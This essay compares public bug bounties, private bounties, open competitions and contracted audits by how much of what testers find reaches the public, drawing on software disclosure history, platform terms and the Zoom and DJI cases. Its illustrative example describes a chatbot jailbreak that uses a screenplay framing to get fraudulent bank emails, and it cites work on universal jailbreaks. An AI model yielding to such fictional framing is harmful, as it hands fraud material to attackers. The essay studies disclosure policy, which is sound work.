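# Open bounty competitions, contracted audits and the public disclosure of AI vulnerabilities

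## What counts as public disclosure, and what is being compared

Companies that develop AI systems rely partly on outsiders to find weaknesses in them, mostly in two ways. A developer can invite a large number of testers, many of whom it has never met, and pay those who find something, which is called a bug bounty in software security. Or it can engage a few people, or a specialist firm, to examine the system under an agreement, which is an audit. Software companies have used both for decades. Both can produce a list of weaknesses in a product that other people use, and someone has to decide how much of that list to publish.

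There seems to be no controlled comparison of how much reaches the public under each arrangement. The evidence consists of policy texts, case histories and surveys. Any estimate depends a good deal on what counts as a finding and what counts as publishing it.

### The terms, with one flaw followed through them

CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. If the developer's intentions count as the policy, an AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system's model, safeguards or surrounding software that lets someone cause an effect the developer meant to prevent. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input or technique that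 makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel use the broader term "flaws", which includes problems such as bad mental health advice that can hurt people without any attack. They also observe that developers' bounties often cover only security flaws. The narrower term "vulnerabilities" therefore fits the programmes compared here better.

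Suppose Ana, a tester, notices that a chatbot refuses to write fraudulent bank emails but will write them if she asks for them as props in a screenplay. This is a jailbreak, and she can do several things with it.

- She tells the developer and nobody else. This is a private report. The developer may fix the problem and thank her, and the public learns nothing unless someone takes a further step.
- She tells the developer first and publishes after a fix, or after a period they have agreed on. This is coordinated disclosure, and the waiting period is the embargo.
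- She posts the prompt on social media that afternoon. This is full disclosure: every detail goes to everyone at once, often with no warning to the developer.
- She has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to reveal stated information. Her report stays private for as long as the contract holds.

Coordinated and full disclosure both end in public disclosure, meaning that anyone can read about the finding at some level of detail. A fix alone doesn't count, because the developer can repair Ana's flaw without ever mentioning it. This is called a silent fix, and *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies, advises suppliers against it. The usual objection to silent fixes is that users are slow to install an update when nobody has told them what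 it repairs. That objection is weaker for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, where users install nothing, but the public still has an interest in knowing how often the safeguards fail.

### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

Ana's choice divided software security through the 1990s. According to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), people who found flaws in the early years of computer networks quietly told the vendor, which had little reason to act. CERT/CC verified reports and passed them on, but at first it published only once a fix existed, so a vendor could keep a flaw secret by not fixing it. Some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up. Flaws stayed open for years, Schneier writes, and researchers responded by publishing everything, sometimes with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. *Wearing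 Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of the 1990s hacker underground, also counts open publication among the practices through which hackers established themselves as employable experts.

Vendors hated the practice. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had appeared after researchers demonstrated the flaws they exploited. Schneier granted that published attack code helps criminals, but replied that criminals often know of a flaw already and that vendors fix flaws that embarrass them.

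The settlement was to delay publication until the finder had told the vendor and the vendor had had time to prepare a fix. Vendors called this "responsible disclosure", a name many finders considered loaded. Microsoft dropped the name in July 2010. Its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) describes a process in which the finder reports privately to the vendor, a coordinator or a private service that will pass the report on. The vendor then gets time to diagnose the vulnerability and test a fix before the details are published, though publication can come earlier if attacks are already under way. In a companion post, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris conceded that the new term rested on the same starting premise as the old one. The main addition was a plan for going public when attacks begin.

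In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier argued that the threat to publish gives a vendor almost as much reason to act as publication does, but only while the finder is free to carry it out. If he is right, anything that removes that freedom also removes the vendor's reason to hurry. The lawyer Kendra Albert thinks this has happened. In a 2025 conference talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert describes coordinated disclosure as a bargain in which confidentiality was temporary, and argues that some bounty programmes now break it by making researchers promise silence before they may report at all.

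Schneier and Microsoft both took part in this dispute. Microsoft maintained from its own experience that exploitation rises significantly once details are public. Neither offers figures in these texts. The history makes pressure from free finders a plausible mechanism but can't show how strong that pressure was.

### What "bounty" and "audit" cover

"Bounty" and "audit" are both used loosely. A bounty may be open to anyone or only to a few people under contract, and some of the most productive testers work outside both bounties and audits. The table gives the usual terms, though individual programmes depart from them.

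| Arrangement | Who may enter | Who pays | What the tester signs | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | The developer, for each valid finding | Published programme rules | Usually the developer |
| Private bounty | Invited or accepted testers | The developer, for each valid finding | Programme rules, usually with an NDA | The developer |
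| Open competition | Anyone eligible, for a limited time | The organiser or its sponsors, in prizes | Competition rules | Whoever the rules name, often the organiser |
| Contracted audit | A named person or organisation | The developer or another client, if anyone | A contract, usually with confidentiality terms | Whoever the contract names, often the client |
| Uninvited research | Anyone who can use the product | Nobody, or the researcher's own employer or funder | Nothing beyond the product's terms of use | The researcher |

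A public bounty is open to entrants, but they may not be free to publish what they find. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a taxonomy from the disclosure-policy project disclose.io, says that most bug bounties still let the organisation decide whether to publish, so many findings may never be published. Ahmed (2023), in *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*, describes a similar procedure in a study of 368 firms with public bounties on one large platform. After a firm fixes the flaw and marks the report as resolved, it can choose to publish the contents.

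Bounty programmes vary in how openly they admit testers. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), written for the bounty platform Intigriti by its chief operating officer, describes two levels of access between fully advertised and invitation-only programmes. Some programmes are visible only to testers registered with the platform, while others require testers to apply and reveal the full details only to those they accept. Programmes that admit fewer testers tend to have stricter confidentiality rules. *Private vs. Public Programs*, a help page from HackerOne, another large platform, states that reports to private programmes remain confidential and that testers can't discuss what they find. Palant (2018), in *If your bug bounty program is private why do you have it*, complained that the two biggest platforms also forbade testers to discuss their experience of private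 programmes, so a tester whom a vendor had treated badly couldn't warn others.

Organisations other than the developer can run open competitions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, collaborated on the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge and helped judge it, according to Professional Security. Such organisers may have their own reasons to publish, such as a research paper.

Longpre and Appel classify testers by independence, which helps to place audits among other kinds of testing. In-house staff are first-party evaluators, contracted testers are second-party, and people with no contract are third-party, with grey areas throughout. Testing counts as an audit because of the agreement behind it, whether or not the tester is paid. If the client is a government or a large customer, the developer may not control the report.

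Researchers who test a system uninvited decide for themselves whether and when to publish what they find. An unaffiliated tester has no employment, contract or funding from the developer and owes it no confidentiality. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which instructed US federal agencies to adopt disclosure policies, states that anyone who holds information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time, with or without notice. The main restraints are the researcher's conscience and the law. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, so a researcher may fear a lawsuit or a closed account. A developer can ease that fear with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow stated rules. If Ana starts out on her own but then submits her screenplay trick to a bounty under an NDA, she is no longer unaffiliated for that finding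 and can no longer publish it whenever she likes.

This is why an invitation-only bounty under an NDA is closer to an audit than to a public bounty. In both, the developer chooses the testers, binds them to confidentiality, and decides whether the findings are published. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* likewise explains that permanent non-disclosure is common in private crowdsourced testing because such testing imitates a consulting contract. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, told TechTarget that some companies even persuade a finder to sign an NDA for a private bounty that has no other participants. Such a finder is in the same position as an auditor, except that the finder did the work before seeing the contract.

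An auditor normally gets a fee whatever she finds, while a bounty hunter is paid nothing for failed attempts. An established audit firm may also have enough bargaining power to negotiate a right to publish, while an individual bounty hunter who accepts standard terms does not. This second difference could make audit findings much more likely to be published.

### How much of a finding becomes public

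"Published" can mean anything from one sentence to a full set of attack prompts. Ana's jailbreak could become public at four levels.

1. **Existence.** The developer states that a tester got past the chatbot's fraud safeguards.
2. **Aggregate counts.** The developer reports that outside testers found seven jailbreaks last year and that it has fixed six.
3. **Technical description.** Ana explains that a fictional frame defeats the refusal, on which models and how often, but keeps her wording to herself.
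4. **Full data.** Ana releases the prompts, the model's replies and whatever else another person would need to repeat the test.

Software security has names for part of this range. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes full disclosure from limited disclosure, in which the finder withholds attack code or other technical details but tells users enough to protect themselves. HackerOne's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* offers companies a full and a limited version of a published report. Neither scheme covers aggregate counts, which describe a testing programme rather than a single flaw. Counts contain almost no technical information, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether ten published findings are most of what the testers found or a small selection.

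Announcing that a flaw exists without giving details has worked poorly. Schneier complained in 2001 that vendors simply deny such claims. That year, the cryptographer Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's HDCP video-encryption system but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical", and prospective buyers had no evidence to help them decide whom to trust. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can also help attackers while users are still exposed.

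Full data is less obviously the right goal for AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, strongly criticize the NDAs that AI developers use, but even they would let an NDA cover complete prompts and harmful outputs. They want the right to describe the work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Publishing Ana's fraudulent emails would do little further damage, but weapon instructions from a model stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them.

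An audit that publishes technical descriptions discloses something different from a competition that releases its prompts, so comparing them fairly requires setting the level of disclosure before counting.

### Three measures, and an invented example

Once the level is fixed, there are at least three things to measure: the number of findings published, the share of the arrangement's valid findings that are published, and the time from report to publication.

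Number and share can easily disagree. In this invented example an audit and a competition both publish at the level of a technical description.

| | Audit | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 40 | 1,000 |
| Published | 10 | 50 |
| Share published | 25% | 5% |
| Unpublished | 30 | 950 |

The competition published more findings than the audit (50 against 10) but a smaller share of its total (5% against 25%). Which measure matters more depends on the reader's purpose. A researcher building defences would rather have 50 worked examples than 10. Share matters more to someone judging how well the published findings represent the full set, because whoever picked 50 findings out of 1,000 could easily have picked the flattering ones.

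Average time to publication can mislead because it counts only the findings that were published. Suppose the audit's ten published findings appeared 30 days after the testers reported them, and the competition's fifty appeared after 200. The audit published those findings faster, but both programmes withheld more than half of their valid findings, so the median valid finding in each was never published. A programme could achieve a very short average by publishing one trivial flaw overnight and withholding the rest. The share of valid findings published within a fixed period, such as a year, is a safer measure.

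Real cases are worse than this, first because the denominator is usually unknown. Outsiders can't count findings that stay secret. Ahmed could assemble his data because the platform displays information about public programmes, but private programmes leave no such record. Even the developer's own count depends on what it accepts as valid. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The most common exclusions were jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). A vendor with that exclusion would leave Ana's discovery out of its count instead of recording it as unpublished, which makes the vendor's share look better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers that do accept jailbreaks grade severity themselves, often by unpublished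 rubrics, and have a reputation to protect when they do so.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one finding. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software flaws, because models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Those jailbreaks could count as hundreds of findings or a handful, and the choice can reverse a result. If the 1,000 competition findings in the example came from 100 distinct techniques, and the 50 published ones covered 40 of those, the competition's share rises from 5% to 40% and overtakes the audit's 25% (unless the audit's findings also reduce to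 fewer techniques). Many flaws also transfer from one developer's model to another's, so one technique might count once or once for every model it breaks.

The two arrangements also tend to test different things. Contracted testers often examine a model before release, sometimes with access that ordinary users lack, while public bounties mostly concern products already on sale. A flaw that a developer repairs before release has no users to warn, so silence about it does less harm and may be more common for that reason alone. Competitions may set narrow tasks that produce many similar successes. When an audit leads to fewer published findings than a competition, the cause could be the contract or the target, and comparing one audit with one competition won't show which.

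### The argument in three premises

One explanation of why some findings come out and others don't runs as follows.

- **Contracts decide what bound testers publish.** If a tester has signed an NDA, its terms settle the matter, whether the programme goes by the name of bounty or audit.
- **Ties to the developer favour private reports.** Testers who know the developer's staff, or who hope for more work from it, will tend to report quietly and leave it there, even where no contract requires them to.
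- **Unaffiliated testers make publication likelier.** They can publish their own findings, and the chance that they will gives the developer a reason to go first.

If all three premises hold, a programme's label predicts little about what the public gets to read. The restrictions on its testers and the number of capable people outside it would predict more. But each premise could fail on its own.

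The premise about contracts is too strong if testers mostly stay silent by choice, or if developers regularly publish findings they could have withheld. Albert also argues that confidentiality terms aren't always enforceable, which would mean that agreements restrict testers less than their wording implies. The premise about ties could even be backwards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper report that personal contacts at the companies have been necessary to get findings noticed. Such contacts might also make it easier for a tester to get permission to publish.

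Schneier's history supports the idea that unaffiliated testers exert pressure, but it comes from a period when a finder could expect the vendor to fix a published flaw quickly. The idea also depends on testers disclosing what they find. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them because they lack legal protection and a suitable place to send reports, and researchers who stay silent put little pressure on developers.

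The effects of contracts and ties to the company will be the hardest to tell apart, because testers under contract usually have ties as well. The informative cases are testers with only one of the two, such as a stranger who signs an NDA to enter a bounty or someone with friends at the company who has signed nothing.

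## Who may publish under software bounty rules

Most people who enter a software bounty have no connection to the company whose product they test. If they keep quiet about what they found, the rules they accepted are a more likely reason than loyalty. The large platforms publish their rules, so anyone can compare what a tester may do under them with what someone who hasn't accepted any rules may do.

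### Deadlines outside the bounties

A finder who has signed no agreement can choose when to publish the details and tell the vendor the date. CERT/CC at first published vulnerabilities only once a fix existed. In October 2000 it announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that it would publish them 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000).

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives vendors 45 days before publication, with exceptions. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attacks are under way, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and it doesn't publish every report. It considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also defends publishing flaws that have no fix yet because, in its experience, when no responsible body will publish, finders often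 feel they must do it themselves to make the vendor act.

Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. Under its 2020 rule it published on day 90 whether or not a fix existed. Willis (2021), writing for the team, replaced this with "90+30". If the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero holds back the technical details for another 30 so that users can install the update. If the vendor misses the deadline, the details come out then. (Flaws that attackers are already using get seven days instead of 90.)

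Project Zero has added an earlier step on a trial basis (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that the flaw exists, names the vendor and product, and gives the date the 90 days run out, but no technical details. The announcement is for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products and may not know a fix is coming.

Vendors mostly meet these deadlines. By the start of 2020 they were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days, according to the team's own figure in Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. That fits Schneier's argument that a credible threat to publish makes vendors act. But there is no comparable set of reports without a deadline, and vendors may well respond faster to Google than to an individual researcher.

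Payment doesn't rule out a deadline either. The security company Trend Micro buys vulnerabilities from finders through its Zero Day Initiative and passes them to the vendors. *The Disclosure Gap*, a 2026 critique of bounty platforms by the pseudonymous researcher binreaper, notes that Trend Micro gives vendors 120 days and promises never to keep a flaw quiet just because the vendor doesn't want to deal with it. But Trend Micro doesn't make the flawed software, and a vendor that pays finders itself can ask for their silence in return.

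### What publication does to patches and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) is the best-known test of whether publishing flaws makes vendors patch faster. The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq, and modelled how long each vendor took to release a patch. At any given moment, an unpatched flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched if it was already public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

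If a hypothetical vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait for a patch is 50 days. Multiplying that chance by two and a half, to 5%, shortens the average wait to 20 days. The real effect is large, though it may not be as steady over time.

However, the choice of which flaws to publish was not random. People may have published flaws that were easier to fix or that vendors already had reason to fix quickly. The data also come from the early 2000s, when vendors were less used to handling reports. And the study measures the effect of actual publication, while a deadline works mostly by making vendors expect it. The study is therefore decent evidence that publicity makes vendors act faster, but weaker evidence of how much a bounty's silence clause slows them today.

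Research on attacks partly supports both sides of the old dispute between Schneier and Microsoft. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, 2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that a patch for a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then declined. A plausible reason is that attackers compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Bilge and Dumitraş (*Before We Knew It*, 2012) searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

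So criminals sometimes know about a flaw before it is disclosed, as Schneier maintained, and exploitation rises afterwards, as Microsoft maintained. Attackers may also be getting faster. HackerOne claimed in 2026 that they now need only hours after disclosure to exploit a flaw, while companies had sped up their repairs by just 19% in a year. HackerOne sells help with this problem, so its claim needs some caution. Even if true, the claim supports delaying publication until users have the fix. It does little to justify silence years later, and even less for a flaw on a company's own servers, where the repair protects everyone at once.

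### The platforms' terms

Bounty platforms set their rules on publication in several overlapping documents, and a company's own programme policy usually overrides them. The main ones here are HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (27 July 2026 version), Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* and Intigriti's *Researcher Terms & Conditions*. For YesWeHack, a French platform, the table relies on binreaper's reading of its 2025 conditions.

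| Platform and setting | Does publication need the company's consent? | If the company never answers | Reports the company rejects | Penalty for publishing anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, default | No, but the company can object | A resolved report becomes public within 30 days | Both sides must agree | Final warning, then a permanent ban |
| HackerOne, mutual agreement | Yes | Private, with a possible way out after 180 days | Both sides must agree | The same |
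| HackerOne, private programme | Non-disclosure by default | Private | Private | The same |
| Bugcrowd | Yes | Private | Private without consent | Suspension, or a ban if the tester has earlier penalties |
| Intigriti | Yes, and the platform's too | Private | Private without consent | From a warning to a permanent ban, plus liability for damages |
| YesWeHack | No procedure for asking | Private | Private | One-month suspension for a first breach |

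**HackerOne** is the only one of the four that ever treats silence as agreement to disclosure. It does so only for reports that the company has marked "Resolved", and a single objection prevents disclosure. A company that wants more control can ask HackerOne for the mutual-agreement setting. Only private programmes can use the strictest setting, which disables disclosure altogether, according to HackerOne's *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

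Many accounts of HackerOne, including binreaper's, quote a 2019 "last resort" clause that let a tester publish after 180 days if the company was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline for disclosure. The 2026 version applies only if the company has left a formal request unanswered for 180 days, the tester has followed up at least every 30 days, and the programme's own policy does not forbid publication. A company that refused to name a date could eventually lose control of the report under the 2019 wording, but it can now keep control by replying to the request with a refusal.

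HackerOne's documents also conflict. The standards let a resolved report go public after 30 days of silence, but HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires testers to get explicit approval before making any details public, whatever the report's status. A tester who publishes without approval can lose both the reward and the account. Testers would be wise to ask HackerOne before relying on a company's silence.

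According to HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the duty of confidentiality in private programmes never expires. But a private programme may opt into coordinated disclosure, which lets the tester publish on a blog or in a journal without mentioning that the programme is on HackerOne. Some private programmes let testers "disclose" reports only to one another, which helps them avoid duplicate work but isn't public disclosure.

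Under **Bugcrowd**'s rules, every submission is the company's confidential information unless the programme's brief says otherwise. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure as the default for new public programmes, under which the two sides must agree on a date and on how much detail to release. If the brief has no disclosure policy or is ambiguous, the tester must assume that nothing may be published.

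Testers also assign their results, and their rights in them, to Bugcrowd. Intigriti and HackerOne leave ownership with the tester, but on Intigriti this does little to help testers publish because the duty of confidentiality still applies. If a tester finds a flaw outside a programme's scope and wants to keep the right to publish it, Bugcrowd allows them to avoid its terms by reporting the flaw directly to the company.

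Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* sets the penalties using points. Threatening to disclose a submitted vulnerability adds three points, enough for a final warning. Disclosing it adds four, enough for a temporary suspension, and five or more points mean a ban. On paper, a tester who warns the company and then publishes receives seven points and a ban, while one who publishes without warning receives only a suspension. This is odd because disclosure practice depends on warning vendors first, though Bugcrowd can adjust the penalty in either case.

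HackerOne likewise forbids threats to disclose a flaw in breach of a programme's policy, and treats a threat made to extract a larger bounty as a serious violation. Forbidding extortion is reasonable, but the general ban also applies to a tester who only wants the flaw fixed, and it rules out the kind of pressure that Schneier thought made vendors act.

**Intigriti** requires testers to get written approval from both the company and the platform before publishing a report, and the company may cut parts of it. Intigriti's *Public disclosure of submissions* applies this to every report, whatever its severity or state. Until approval arrives, the tester may not reveal even the type of vulnerability or the company's name. Announcing that a flaw exists, as Project Zero now does within a week, would break the rule.

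Intigriti can also make testers pay for any damage caused by a breach, and it may disclose a pseudonymous tester's real identity if it or the company has reasonable grounds to believe the tester broke the terms. Its own sanctions are more graduated under its *Community Code of Conduct*, which provides for a board that weighs intent and impact, an appeal every 30 days, and sometimes a review by independent experts from the University of Leuven.

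**YesWeHack** has no procedure for requesting publication and requires its users to keep everything they learn through the service confidential, according to binreaper. Testers must delete their reports when a programme ends, and the company owns the reports once it pays. A tester loses five of their seven points for a first unauthorised disclosure, which leads to a month's suspension. A company could presumably permit publication in its programme rules. Binreaper tests for all of these platforms and plainly dislikes their terms, but quotes the clauses at length.

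Taken together, the terms support the premise about contracts. They range from publication by default to permanent silence, sometimes on the same platform.

### One report under different rules

Suppose Ana finds that a photo-editing program will run an attacker's code if a user opens a specially made picture. She reports it on 1 March. The company fixes it on 10 April and marks her report as resolved. That day she asks for permission to publish, and nobody replies.

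Under HackerOne's default setting, her report becomes public by 10 May. If she had stayed outside the platform and followed Project Zero's policy, she would have published on the same date, 30 days after the fix. A permissive bounty therefore doesn't delay publication when the company fixes the flaw and doesn't object.

Under mutual agreement, the researcher must keep sending reminders until 7 October, and can then publish only if the programme's own policy allows it. If the company refuses on 6 October, the report stays private. Bugcrowd's nondisclosure policy sets no date after which she may publish.

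The gap is wider if the company decides that the flaw is harmless. Suppose it closes Ana's report on 10 April as "Informative", HackerOne's label for a report with no security impact, changes nothing and pays her no bounty. Even on the default setting, she now needs the company's agreement to publish, because HackerOne's FAQ forbids testers to disclose rejected reports without it. It's unclear whether the 180-day clause would override this rule. If she followed Project Zero's policy, she would publish on 30 May whether or not the company had fixed the flaw.

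Binreaper argues that companies can exploit this by dismissing a serious flaw to keep it secret. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, and many rejected reports are worthless. HackerOne says only about 25% of the findings it receives prove exploitable. It also tells companies that have opted into coordinated disclosure to treat an informative report as if it were resolved. Publishing a report should do little harm if the company is right that it describes no security problem, so confidentiality matters most for reports the company has misjudged.

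### Two testers who refused

In March 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, found that a website could force a visitor's Mac into a Zoom video call with the camera on. Zoom's program installed a small web server on the user's computer that accepted instructions from web pages. The server remained after the user uninstalled Zoom and could reinstall the program without the user's permission. Leitschuh described the flaw in *Zoom Zero Day*, an article he published that July, and estimated that it exposed more than four million webcams.

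He emailed Zoom the details on 26 March with a 90-day deadline and a suggested quick fix. Zoom offered him a reward through its private bounty program, but he declined because the program's policy would have barred him from publishing even after Zoom had patched the flaw. Zoom confirmed the problem in April but, by his account, didn't meet him to discuss the repair until 11 June. The deadline passed on 24 June with only the quick fix in place, which he considered inadequate, and in early July the camera flaw could briefly be exploited again. He published on 8 July.

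Zoom at first defended the web server, which saved users a click when joining a meeting. It called the risk low and said non-disclosure terms were common in private bounties. A day after the article appeared, Zoom released an update that removed the server. Apple then sent out an update to delete it from Macs, including those whose owners had uninstalled Zoom and so would not have received Zoom's update. Zoom had made only a partial fix during more than three months of private reporting, but it removed the server within two days of the publicity. This is only one case, and Zoom might have removed the server eventually, but it's hard to believe it would have done so that week.

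Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, turned down terms that came with a larger reward. In August 2017, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty of up to $30,000 before publishing its rules. Finisterre, who had studied DJI's drones, learned that its developers had left secret keys on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The keys opened DJI's cloud storage, where he saw customers' flight logs and identity documents, including passports. He asked whether DJI's servers were in scope, was told they were, and sent a 31-page report. DJI told him he had earned the top reward.

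According to *Why I walked away from $30,000 of DJI bounty money*, the contract DJI offered the researcher restricted what he could say and gave him no protection from legal action. While he was negotiating, DJI's lawyers sent a letter that demanded he destroy the data and raised the possibility of charges under the US computer crime statute. He consulted four lawyers, who all thought the agreement was risky to sign. In November he gave up the money and published his account along with the correspondence.

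DJI gave a different account, calling Finisterre a hacker who had gained unauthorised access to a server and insisting that its terms were standard ones meant to protect confidential data and allow time for repairs. It also accused him of making threats when he didn't get his way. The published emails support his claim that DJI had told him its servers were in scope, but they can't show how the contract would have worked in practice, because he never signed it.

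In both cases the company presented its terms after the finder had done the work and sent the details. Each man could still refuse, and the only consequences were the lost money and, for Finisterre, some alarming letters. HackerOne now formally offers a choice like Leitschuh's. A tester who intends to pursue coordinated disclosure despite a programme's restrictions should say so at the start, and the company then doesn't have to pay.

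We can learn little from the two stories about how often testers turn down a reward so that they can publish. Those refusals become known because the testers publish, but testers who accept a reward stay out of view by design. There may be hundreds of them for each tester who refuses, as Leitschuh did, or very few.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Katie Moussouris, who became HackerOne's chief policy officer after leaving Microsoft, has criticised confidential bounties. In 2020 she told the magazine *CSO* that buyers had come to want silence and that the platforms had changed their business to sell it. She has long urged companies to learn to take reports from anyone and fix the flaws before they offer money. In her view, a company that runs a private bounty without an open channel can look receptive while controlling who may speak.

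In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, the lawyer Amit Elazari examined bounty terms and argued that companies were in effect writing the law of security research for themselves. Testers can't negotiate the terms, and many programmes left them open to lawsuits even when they had been invited to hack. Her main remedy was a standard safe harbour, which would not by itself give anyone the right to publish. But a tester who depends on the company's goodwill for legal protection has a further reason not to publish against its wishes.

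Kendra Albert wants platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure. Albert also advises hackers to understand their rights when they submit, because not every such term is enforceable under contract law. CERT/CC similarly urges finders to consider the legal effect of an NDA before they report.

HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024) treat the contents of a submission as confidential information, but exclude anything the recipient already possessed. Ana could argue that she possessed her own discovery before anyone disclosed it to her. The company could answer that she also accepted the separate disclosure rules. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) bind her to the programme's own policy as soon as she submits. Bugcrowd's terms have a similar exclusion for information that someone develops independently, but also a clause making every submission confidential.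 It is uncertain how a court would read either platform's terms.

The damages a company could claim also vary by platform. HackerOne's terms exclude claims between the parties for lost profits or lost goodwill, the losses a company would most likely complain of after an embarrassing publication. Intigriti's liability clause has no such limit. But HackerOne can enforce silence without going to court, because it can close a member's account at its sole discretion. For someone who earns a living from bounties, that may be a worse threat than a lawsuit. Most testers would still comply even if Albert is right about the law.

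The platforms reply that private programmes bring in companies that would otherwise accept no reports. A company new to bounty programmes may have hundreds of unfixed flaws and two people to fix them. If it must let anyone test its systems and publish the results, it may prefer to do nothing. With 20 invited testers who promise not to publish, it fixes some flaws, gains confidence and perhaps opens the programme to everyone later. Intigriti claims only that companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold even a flaw they have fixed.

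This argument has some merit, because fixing a flaw helps users even if the flaw is never made public. But it is strongest for an inexperienced company's first year, and the terms usually have no end date. Binreaper found one platform that sets a limit, the Dutch firm Zerocopter, at five years after the agreement ends. The argument also assumes that the company would otherwise accept no reports. Zoom, which had a private bounty, took Leitschuh's report by email and worked on it even though he hadn't signed the NDA. Figures on how many private programmes later open to the public would help to settle the matter, but the platforms don't seem to publish them.

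### What testers want, and how much comes out

Many testers may not mind limits on publishing. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, a 2023 study, Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important, which surprised the researchers. The worst problems were with communication, such as companies not responding or disputing a report.

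Publishing a finding mainly brings reputation, so these testers had less reason to publish than the hackers of the 1990s who built their reputations on Bugtraq. If the sample is typical, some findings would stay private even under terms that allowed publication, because the tester has been paid and moved on. That weakens the case for blaming contracts alone. But the survey reached people who were already hunting bounties. Researchers who care strongly about publishing may have read the terms and gone elsewhere, as HackerOne tells them to do when the programme is private.

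There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of valid reports that become public. Dividing the number of reports that HackerOne displays by the number of submissions would be misleading, because HackerOne confirms only about 25% of submissions as exploitable. If it published all of those and nothing else, the result would be about 25% rather than 100%.

Binreaper has asked the platforms to report how many disclosures companies block and how many valid findings they close as informative. Even those counts would leave out testers who never asked for permission to publish because they expected a refusal.

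## What AI bounties and competitions let testers publish

AI developers run bounties on the same platforms as software companies, and their terms for ordinary security flaws look much the same. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both handle these reports in separate programmes with their own rules on publication.

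### Which AI flaws companies agree to hear about

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which they found by merging the market-research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI-related categories. They checked the standard file where websites post security contacts, the bounty platforms and each company's own site, and also used search engines. They found no policy at 96 companies (36%). Another 21 (8%) offered little more than a contact address, about 16% took reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bounty.

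Only 48 companies (18%) referred to AI risks in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 of the passages and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Companies that develop the underlying models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no way to report a flaw.

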